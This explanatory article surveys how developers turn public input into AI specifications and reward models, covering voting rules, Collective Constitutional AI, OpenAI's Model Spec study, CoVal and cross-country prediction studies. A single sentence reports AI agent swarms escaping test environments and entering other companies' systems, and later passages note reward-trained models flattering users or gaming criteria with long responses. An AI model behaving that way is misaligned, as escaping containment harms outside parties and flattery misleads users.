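# Collective input procedures for setting AI values, and whether their results hold when the population changes

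## What is a collective input procedure, and what can change after it has been run?

A collective input procedure gathers many people's judgments about how an AI system should behave and combines them into guidance for that system. This guidance is usually a specification or a reward model. A specification, also called a constitution, is a document of principles or rules that a developer trains the system to follow. A reward model is a separate model that learns to score the system's responses from people's comparisons, and the developer then trains the system to produce responses that score well. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have used both.

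In a collective input procedure, a developer asks a particular group of people a particular set of questions to guide an AI system's values. The system then serves other people, with other requests, for as long as it stays in use. How far the group's guidance still holds depends on what has changed since the procedure was run and which part of the process the change affects.

### From people to model behaviour

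A collective input procedure starts with recruitment. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a developer often cannot ask all the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. The developer can instead ask a representative sample, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say. The paper reports that in practice researchers had mostly hired raters through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The consulted population is the people who answer, and the affected population is everyone who uses the system or lives with its effects.

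Procedures differ in what they ask participants to do. Raters for a reward model typically see one prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. Other procedures ask for ratings on a scale, or for votes on proposed principles. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked participants to write what they wanted a model to do and avoid for each prompt. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a more indirect format, in which an AI agent interviews a participant and then argues on that participant's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Conitzer and colleagues want any format to be natural for people to use, informative about their values, and usable in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically, for example, would meet the first and third criteria but reveal nothing about their values.

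The procedure must then combine many answers into one. Sometimes the organisers choose a rule for this and announce it, but in reward-model training usually nobody does. The standard method assumes a single true standard of quality, which raters report with some noise, and fits one score per response to everyone's comparisons. Even where raters really disagree, the fitting produces a single ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this literature, presents a theorem showing that, under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

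The combined result becomes a text or a reward model, often after editing. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a procedure that turned public preferences from Polis, an online platform for deliberation, into a constitution and then fine-tuned a language model on it. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had converted input from more than 1,000 people worldwide into guidelines and reviewed them internally. It adopted some changes to the specification its models learn from, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

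The next step is training. In the original form of constitutional training, as Conitzer and colleagues summarise it, a model revises its own draft to fit a principle from the constitution, and a second model, given principles, chooses the better of two responses. Those choices train a reward model, so a written constitution also leads to training on scores. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it uses its constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses the document to construct training data. Training on scores can enlarge small errors. Halpern and colleagues point out that, under strong optimisation, a slight difference in score between two responses can shift a large share of the system's output from one to the other.

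Finally, people use the system. The deployment distribution is how often they make each kind of request, and it may not resemble the list of prompts that the raters saw.

### How a rule combines answers

The combining step brought social choice theory into AI alignment. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Conitzer and colleagues, writing after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, argued that developers were already aggregating preferences in an opaque way and would repeat known mistakes unless they chose their aggregation rules deliberately. They expected deliberate choice to produce fairer systems, wider acceptance, and better answers on factual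 matters, where many judgments together can be more accurate than one. Their position paper offers a research agenda and small worked examples but no experiments.

A profile is the complete list of the participants' preferences or votes. An aggregation rule is a function F that takes a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ), with one ranking R per participant, and returns a collective choice, ranking or score. The rule's domain is the set of preferences that the organisers assume participants can hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the name "universal domain" for the most demanding case, in which people may rank the options in any order and the rule must still return a result.

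Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 people's preferences over three options for which well-known voting rules produce different results. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which party to vote for. The three options could be to advise (name a party), balance (set out each party's case) or decline.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | advise | balance | decline |
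| 4 | advise | decline | balance |
| 9 | balance | decline | advise |
| 4 | decline | advise | balance |
| 2 | decline | balance | advise |

A majority vote between two options picks the one that more people prefer. Here 12 people prefer "advise" to "balance" and 11 prefer the reverse, so "advise" wins. With all three options on the ballot, no option is the first choice of more than half the group. Plurality voting picks the option with the most first choices, which is "balance" with 9, against 8 for "advise" and 6 for "decline".

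The Borda score gives an option one point for every option that a participant ranks below it, so here a first place earns two points and a second place one. Decline wins with 25 points, from 6 first places and 13 second places, while balance gets 24 and advise 20. Instant runoff, another common rule, removes the option with the fewest first places, which is decline, and transfers its six ballots to their next choice. Advise then beats balance 12 to 11, so the same 23 rankings have now produced three different winners.

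The pairwise votes explain why the rules can pick different options. Advise beats balance 12 to 11, balance beats decline 13 to 10, and decline beats advise 15 to 8. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another even though each of the 23 people has a consistent ranking. One person can break the cycle by changing their ranking. If somebody in the top row comes to prefer balance to advise, balance beats advise 12 to 11 and still beats decline 13 to 10. Balance is then the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote.

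A rule may fail to select a Condorcet winner even when there is one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, relabelled in the same way, 34% of people rank advise first, balance second and decline last; 33% rank balance first, decline second and advise last; and 33% rank decline first, balance second and advise last. Plurality picks advise, which 66% of people put last, although balance would beat either rival by about two to one. Theorists have argued since Condorcet and Borda about how much it should matter that an option is a Condorcet winner. According to *Voting Methods*, Condorcet counted how many pairwise contests an option wins, while Borda also considered the margins.

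Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can at once accept every possible profile, return a consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options solely by how people rank that pair, and prevent any one person from dictating the result. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that rules must give up the condition on pairs. The choice between two responses can then depend on which third response is presented with them.

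### Five things that can change

The mix of groups in a population can change while opinion within each group stays the same. Suppose a developer asks the users of a medical assistant whether it should leave out safety warnings, and 80% of health workers and 30% of patients say yes. If health workers make up 60% of the people asked and patients the other 40%, 60% of the whole group say yes (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). A year later the company releases a free version and patients make up 80% of users, so 40% of the whole group would say yes (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%).

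New people may have preferences that nobody in the consulted population had. Three options allow six rankings, but the 23 people in the table hold only five of them. Nobody ranks balance first, advise second and decline last. School pupils who start to use the assistant might have that ranking. Changing the weight given to each of the 23 people could not represent those pupils, because none of the 23 shares their ranking.

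People also change their minds, sometimes because of the procedure itself. Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each participant talked with AI agents directly, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave input to a single AI model. Their views moved significantly in each process, and more in direct discussion than when an agent spoke for them. The other speakers were AI agents playing invented people, so discussion among humans might shift views by a different amount. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, and treats how the collective output should change as individual views change over time as a basic design question, alongside representation and aggregation.

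The options can also change. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split 26% and 26%, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This situation is common with language models, because a model that generates candidate responses for people to judge can easily word the same answer two ways.

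The kinds of requests an AI system receives can also change after the procedure has been run. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) holds the request fixed and treats the AI system as a social choice function, with stakeholders as the voters and possible outputs as the candidates. Under that model, nobody has yet voted on a new kind of request. Swarms of AI agents are a current example. Anthis and colleagues chose them as a topic for their simulated deliberations because swarms had, in numerous incidents, escaped test environments and got into other companies' systems. People whom a developer once consulted about a chatbot's tone had no opportunity to say what a swarm may do. OpenAI cites greater capabilities as one reason its specification, the Model Spec, has changed substantially since the first version in 2024.

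A reward model has to generalize across several of these changes without new input from people. Halpern and colleagues say it must generalize from the responses that raters judged to unseen ones, from selected prompts to unseen ones, and from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. For a related proposal, a model that predicts how a given person would rate a response, Conitzer and colleagues hope for good predictions as long as the person, the prompt and the responses come from the same distribution as the training data, a condition that any of the five changes can break.

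### A changed result and a failed rule

In the medical example, support for leaving out warnings fell from 60% to 40%, so a new majority vote would reverse the decision. Majority rule has worked as intended, because its result is supposed to follow the votes. Positive responsiveness, one of the conditions that together distinguish it from other voting rules, requires that votes moving towards an option never move the result away from it. The old specification no longer fits the current users, and the developer can fix that by asking users again.

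A rule fails when it loses a property for which the organisers chose it. Suppose the organisers' rule is to choose the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, and they apply it to the version of the 23 people in which balance is the Condorcet winner. If one person then moves advise above balance, the cycle returns and no option wins under the rule. A second survey would not help, because the same people would give the same consistent rankings, which would produce the same cycle. The organisers would need a different rule or a principled way to break the cycle.

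If every participant prefers one response to another, a reasonable rule ranks it higher, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward learning can also fail this test and rank it lower. A reward model computes all its scores from one shared set of parameters, and fitting those parameters to the other comparisons can push the unanimously preferred response below its rival. The proof covers a simplified, linear reward model, though later work extended the result to richer ones. The proof shows that this can happen for some population, but not how often it does.

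A change in the population can also give people a reason to vote falsely. Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and the rule takes the average. If all three think the response deserves a 6, nobody gains by lying. If one of them is then replaced by someone who thinks it deserves a 3, the honest average is 5, but the newcomer can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. Under a median rule, the result would be 6 with or without the lie. Conitzer and colleagues, who use these numbers, also recall a theorem that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards manipulation. It would therefore be too strict to say that a rule has failed whenever somebody could gain from a false vote. The average failed here in a narrower sense, because the change in the group created a reason to lie that didn't exist before.

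Even when the rule works, the developer may apply its result to people whom nobody asked. If the medical assistant's developer never repeats the vote, the 60% still correctly describes the first group, but the result also applies to the patients who now make up most of the users. No property of majority rule determines whether it suits them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the standard definition of an aggregation rule assumes a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different mathematical objects. The developer would need evidence about the patients to learn how closely their views resemble those of the people it consulted.

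## How do existing procedures turn public input into rules for an AI system?

In the medical example, a majority vote settled one yes-or-no question. Developers who have consulted the public started with messier material, such as free-text statements, rankings of responses and written reasons, and had to convert it into a document or a score. A formula does part of the conversion. Staff, or language models they use, do the rest, and some of their choices have determined what the text included.

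### Voting on principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not track. Unscreened participants in the pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements, so the researchers admitted only people who already knew something about AI, meaning those who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it.

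Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, as well as proposals it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible. For example, one participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity. The researchers left this out because a new constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything, though a developer could still have acted on that wish in another way.

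The average participant cast fewer than 40 votes, so most people never voted on most of the 275 statements. An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike and found two such opinion groups. To choose among the statements, the researchers estimated how each group would vote on them. They then gave each statement a score between 0 and 1, called group-aware consensus, which is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement.

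The score ranks the statements but does not determine how many should go into the constitution. The researchers matched the length of Anthropic's own constitution because they knew their training method worked with a constitution of roughly that length. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, split the public statements into ideas by hand, and worked down the ranking until they had 95 there too. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the statements were excluded. If Anthropic's staff had earlier written a longer constitution, the public's constitution would also have included less popular principles.

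The rule also left gaps where participants disagreed. Under one proposed statement, the AI would put the common good above individual rights, and under another, it would put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won agreement across the two groups, so the constitution contains neither, and the process gave the model no guidance on this question.

Staff then merged statements that expressed similar ideas. Three people did this independently and resolved their differences by consensus. Anthropic's post on *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right trade-off. Finally, staff reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that…", the form the training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful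 response. This rewording turns a requirement into a comparison, so a statement that an AI should never do something becomes an instruction to pick whichever of two responses does it less.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution. About half of the concepts overlap. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's own version has four principles about not offending people from non-Western backgrounds or from less industrialised or less wealthy countries, while none of the public principles mentions other countries or cultures. This is not very surprising, since only US adults took part, but people elsewhere might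 well have proposed such principles.

Some of the 75 principles also conflict. One favours the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", and another favours the response that best shows "a knowledge of boundaries". Participants had voted on each statement separately, and the researchers left the trade-offs to the model.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, and staff judgment affected this step too. Early versions of both models apologised for being harmful when a user typed "hey", so staff reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until the models behaved more sensibly. Staff also used the same training prompts for both constitutions, which they later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Principles that the public had voted for could therefore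 have little effect on the model.

The model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and the model trained on the staff-written constitution scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. The public model showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a bias test. On US opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, *Collective Constitutional AI* reports a gap that is only just statistically significant, but its text and table differ on which model did better. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

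The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether a model followed its constitution. They did find suggestive differences when they read the models' responses. For instance, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real and the other model refused to answer, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a normally capable model on the public's principles, but much weaker evidence that the model does what those people wanted.

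### Looking for disagreement with an existing specification

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI started with its existing Model Spec and looked for places where people disagreed with it. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Spec. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

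A language model that OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same four responses by applying the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI had already trained that model on data related to human preferences, and says this probably influenced the model's reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, and a different model might have produced a different figure. OpenAI also selected the prompts, so the study could find disagreements only on subjects the company had thought to include.

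OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the Spec, neither of which decided what to change by public vote. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led version to work badly with many more participants.

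Both methods have to infer a general rule from preferences about particular responses. A person who ranks a blunt answer above a cautious one on a political question may want bluntness about politics, or bluntness in general, or may have found the cautious answer badly written. OpenAI collected explanations partly to narrow down these possibilities, but did not check the final proposals with the participants.

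OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the participants had no reason to consider, such as mass manipulation. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and the more authority a rule had, the less willing OpenAI was to change it in response to public input.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the new wording makes clear that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a particular politician or party. OpenAI calls a change like this a clarification, because participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported.

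Participants also favoured letting the model write more tailored political content and, for consenting adults, erotica. The website LLMBase reported that OpenAI kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and deferred the change on erotica pending more research and product work. Both decisions are defensible. Somebody comparing four responses to one prompt has little reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending a million tailored messages. But a developer could use the same argument against almost any preference it disliked, since participants rarely see the wider effects of a rule. The public's influence on the Spec therefore depended heavily on the discretion of OpenAI's reviewers.

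### Scoring responses by participants' criteria

The participants in OpenAI's study also judged what a good response should contain. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned those judgments into a dataset for scoring models. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria and rated them from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant the model should avoid what the criterion described, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its writer's rating.

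Language-model classifiers removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as one that wanted the model to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria remained, for 986 prompts. The full version of CoVal keeps all of them, including those that conflict. To score a response, one adds up the contributions of the criteria that it satisfies, where criterion i contributes

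r̄ᵢ × nᵢ^(1/4).

Here r̄ᵢ is the criterion's mean signed rating and nᵢ is the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum divided by the highest achievable score for the prompt, and a model's overall score is its mean score across prompts.

The fourth root gives only a little extra weight to criteria with many raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10, so one enthusiast can count as much as 16 people who are mildly in favour. Averaging also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, as if all 16 had been indifferent.

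The core version keeps up to four criteria for each prompt. Language models, with human review, first reword every criterion as something a response should do. For example, "encourage men-only job adverts", which has a negative rating, becomes an instruction not to encourage them. The models then merge criteria that repeat each other, adjust the ratings, and select the criteria with the highest average ratings that are compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts end up with four. A response's score is the share of these criteria that it satisfies, with each weighted equally.

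Requiring the criteria to be compatible removes some disagreements from the record. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another to include relevant Islamic context. The core version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their participant pool, because it keeps the strongest signals in the data. A developer who used only the core version would see four compatible criteria and could easily conclude that people had agreed.

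The scores track even the original participants' preferences fairly loosely. On the responses those participants had ranked, the full version put 61% of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking, and the core version 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare OpenAI's models, which generally satisfied about two of the four core criteria. They present CoVal as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating a higher score as better. The participants' criteria can conflict with other principles, such as safety, and a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long responses that superficially address each criterion.

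### Asking for values and reasons

Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed in 2024, is meant to identify the values behind people's preferences. Participants vote on which of two values is wiser in a given context. A value that few people hold at first can win if others come to see it as wiser. Because each vote applies to a particular context, the method does not need a single ranking of values for every situation. For example, directness might be wiser than gentleness when somebody asks about a tax deadline, but gentleness might be wiser when somebody has just lost a parent.

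*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) infers principles from the reasons people give for their choices, because a choice alone is compatible with many principles. In one example, a user writes a sentence containing two nonsense words, and both candidate responses politely ask for clarification. The rater prefers the longer response. An observer might conclude that the rater values detail, but in the explanation the rater objects to the shorter response's dismissive tone.

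The researchers used raters' explanations from an existing dataset, HelpSteer2, and answers from a survey called PRISM, in which people described the principles they thought an AI should follow. They did not recruit anybody to supply new principles. A language model rewrote the explanations and answers as candidate principles, an algorithm grouped similar candidates, and the language model summarised the most central ones in each group.

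To choose among the principles that came from raters' explanations, Bell and colleagues tested how well each one predicted the raters' choices. A language model applied the principle to each pair of responses and picked a winner, or abstained if the principle was irrelevant. The score was

correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right in all nine of its relevant comparisons scores 9/18, or 0.5, while one that is right in 70 out of 91 scores 70/100, or 0.7. This makes it harder for a principle to score well by chance on a few comparisons, but a principle about a rare emergency will tend to score lower than one about tone, however much people care about emergencies.

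Bell and colleagues included the survey partly because concerns about safety and harm seldom come up in ordinary use. The survey answers included no choices to predict, so the researchers scored the survey principles by how similar in meaning the statements in a group were, as a rough proxy for consensus. The final constitution took the five best principles from each source.

The researchers then showed 51 people this constitution and another that an older method had inferred from choices alone. Of the 51, 41 preferred the new one for personal use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the US population. It is hard to know how much of this preference is due to the raters' explanations, because the new constitution also drew on the survey, whose answers mention safety and fairness far more often. All the participants who commented that they valued safety, ethics or fairness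 preferred the new constitution. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They judged that 11% of the responses from the model with the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

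They say their scores do not measure public support, because the people who supplied the reasons never saw the resulting principles. They want developers to check a constitution with the people it will affect before using it. Participants in OpenAI's study did not review its proposals for the Model Spec either, so the same caution applies to those proposals.

### What has reached current specifications

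OpenAI has changed its Model Spec in response to public input, but its staff still write and approve it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many changes since the first release to public feedback from sources including feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". For an earlier version, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

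These are the company's own accounts, and it is unclear from a general credit to public feedback how much of the text would have been different without it. The clarification on political content is more informative because it links specific wording to one consultation. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Updates also follow from problems staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products.

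In its 2023 experiment, Anthropic used the public's principles as a model's whole constitution, but it built that model for research. At the time, Claude used a constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

The populations and rules differed as follows.

| Procedure | People whose input it used | Rule for combining the input | What staff or models decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Highest agreement across two opinion groups, up to 95 ideas | Moderation, cut-off, merging and rewording |
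| OpenAI's 2025 study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who read English | No vote on the text; the automated method kept edits that brought the ranker closer to participants' rankings | Drafting of proposals, then internal review |
| CoVal, full version (Hitzig and colleagues) | The same pool as OpenAI's 2025 study | Sum of mean rating × fourth root of the number of raters, divided by the highest achievable score | Removal of unusable criteria |
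| CoVal, core version (Hitzig and colleagues) | The same pool | Up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, equally weighted | Rewording, merging and judging which criteria conflict |
| Inference from reasons (Bell and colleagues) | HelpSteer2 raters and PRISM survey respondents | Five principles that best predict choices, and five from the most closely matching groups of survey statements | Rewriting, grouping and summarising |

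## Does input from one population predict what another wants?

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked roughly a thousand people for guidance on AI models that far more people use. That guidance helps the other users only if it predicts what they want. Researchers have tested this by showing one group's results to new people, by fitting predictive models in some countries and testing them in another, and by asking the same people again later.

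### New raters for old criteria

CoVal scores a response by criteria that participants wrote and rated. To check whether these scores predict other people's preferences, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 297 people from 31 countries who had seen neither CoVal's prompts nor its criteria, and brought back 685 of the original participants. Both groups ranked three responses to each of 140 prompts from CoVal. The first response was the original participants' favourite. A language model had rewritten the second to meet up to three more of the criteria, and had rewritten the third the same number of times only to make it clearer and more helpful.

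When two responses had different scores, both new and returning participants preferred the higher-scoring one in a little over 60% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores carry some information about the preferences of people who had no part in writing the criteria. The similarity between the two groups is more persuasive than the 60% itself, because if the criteria had captured only the quirks of the people who wrote them, the scores should have predicted those people's choices noticeably better.

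No single score can match everybody when people disagree, so 60% may be better than it sounds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. A score that puts A first is right for 70% of them, and no score can do better. Two raters picked at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Hitzig and colleagues show this agreement between raters as a line on their chart of results, but don't state the number. It is a useful measure of how contested the prompts were, but a fairly low bar, because a score that always sided with the majority would usually beat it.

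Predicting a group's overall ranking is easier, since individual differences partly cancel out. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged the participants' rankings for each prompt, the result ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the scores. The average appears to include both returning participants and newcomers, and 70% were returning, so this figure is weaker evidence about newcomers than the 60%.

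This was also a weak test of a change in population, because everyone had opted in to an OpenAI study. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that recruitment channels, eligibility rules and opting in shaped their pool. People who sign up for such a study in a new country probably have a lot in common with earlier participants, such as good internet access and an interest in AI.

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave in general. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor digital access. One team working in the Philippines struggled to transcribe what participants said because speech-recognition tools performed worse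 in their languages. A sample can therefore cover many countries and still miss people with poor digital access in each.

The CoVal study also used prompts for which participants had already written criteria. It tested new people and new responses, but no new kinds of request.

### Predicting opinion in a country left out

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, ran a harder test using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 33,803 people gave one answer or the other. Most of the rest had not heard of AI or did not know. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's answer from their answers on other subjects, such as religion, trust, family life and immigration. They trained it on 23 countries, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every country.

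The measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that the model gives a more favourable prediction for a randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good than for a randomly chosen person who thinks it is bad. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Countries used for training | People used for testing | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 24 together | Other people in the same countries | 0.760 |
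| One country at a time | Other people in that country | 0.731 on average |
| 23 countries | People in the country left out | 0.654 on average |

The models trained on other countries did worse than the models trained on the country itself, even though they had learned from more than twenty times as many people on average. Their scores ranged from 0.482, which is no better than guessing, to 0.747, and were below 0.55 for Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

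Flanders and Nungsari had separately sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values, without using the AI question. Those same four countries made up one group, which the researchers call religious-traditional. In the other two groups, people who thought that science and technology make the world better also tended to think well of AI. The researchers found no clear link in the religious-traditional group, yet it was the most favourable to AI, at 65.7% of those with an opinion. A model trained on the other countries would have relied on optimism about science, which was a poor predictor of views on AI in these four.

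Optimism about science was nonetheless the only predictor that recurred widely. The researchers trained ten models for each country, each on a different random portion of its respondents. Optimism about science was among the top ten predictors in at least one model for all 24 countries, and in at least half the models for 20 of them. No other predictor made the top ten in at least half the models for more than five countries. Birth year and views on immigration each did so for four. Some of the variation between countries is probably noise, because even two models for the same country often had quite different top-ten lists.

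A country can score low without being unusual. Even a model trained on one country's own people scored only 0.535 there, so opinion in that country was hard to predict from these questions whichever population the model was trained on. The study is exploratory, has not been peer reviewed, and rests on one very broad question, whether AI is good for humanity. A person's answer to that question doesn't show whether they think a chatbot should give political advice. For developers, the study is most useful as a warning that a link between background and opinion that holds across 23 countries may fail in another. This matters to anyone who uses such links to correct an unrepresentative sample.

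How well one country predicts another also depends on which two countries are compared. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared how people in different countries answered survey questions. Answers in Jordan, Libya and Egypt were very similar, while answers in Bangladesh, China and Myanmar resembled those of few other countries. Neither Jordan nor Libya was among the 24 countries in *Conditional Values*. Perhaps the model would have predicted Egypt better if it had learned from them, although the two studies used different questions.

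National averages can also hide disagreement within countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to each prompt. One response was balanced, two took opposite sides on a dimension such as traditional against secular values, and one was a language model's ordinary answer. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people clearly leaned each way. A model tuned to a country's average would therefore still serve many people there badly.

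Flanders and Nungsari found something similar when they sorted individuals into eleven groups by their values. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, but differences between groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers, so knowing someone's group barely helped predict their answer.

*PLURAL* (2026) describes a test of whole models instead of survey answers. People in three countries compared a language model with a version that the researchers had aligned using a global dataset of values, without knowing which was which. The estimated chance of preferring the aligned version was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly different from an even split. The test lacks evidence from Malaysia and Zimbabwe because the researchers could not recruit enough people there through their online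 platform.

### Asking the same people again

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the older baseline for comparisons across countries. In 2023 its researchers asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe how they wanted AI to behave, then had them talk to language models and rate the responses. PRISM therefore records both what people say they want in general and what they prefer in a particular conversation. The British and American samples matched each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the participants as a whole were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

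In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of these people, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Even so, 92% agreed that the statement they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted. Nearly half edited it when given the chance, but mostly lightly. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

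This is fairly good evidence that people's general wishes for AI can persist through a large change in how they use it, but it probably overstates how stable those wishes are. Agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than writing the same thing again, and the one-third of participants who came back may have more stable wishes than those who did not.

Kirk and colleagues also trained a small model on the pooled PRISM ratings and had the returning participants compare it with the ordinary version, again without knowing which was which. Participants rated the trained model about 4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They preferred it by a similar margin in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic outside the original data. Adapting the model to each person's past ratings added only about 1.5 points. Much of what the training captured was apparently common to the whole group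 and had lasted two years.

Some of what it captured had little to do with values. Both models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer responses, flattered people more, and acted more like a friend than a tool, and participants tended to reward all three. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for response length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. A preference for long, friendly answers may well carry over to almost any population, but a developer could not infer from this that views about censorship or religion would too. The participants were also the same people whose ratings had trained the model, so the study tested whether the results held across time and topics, but not whether they held in a new population.

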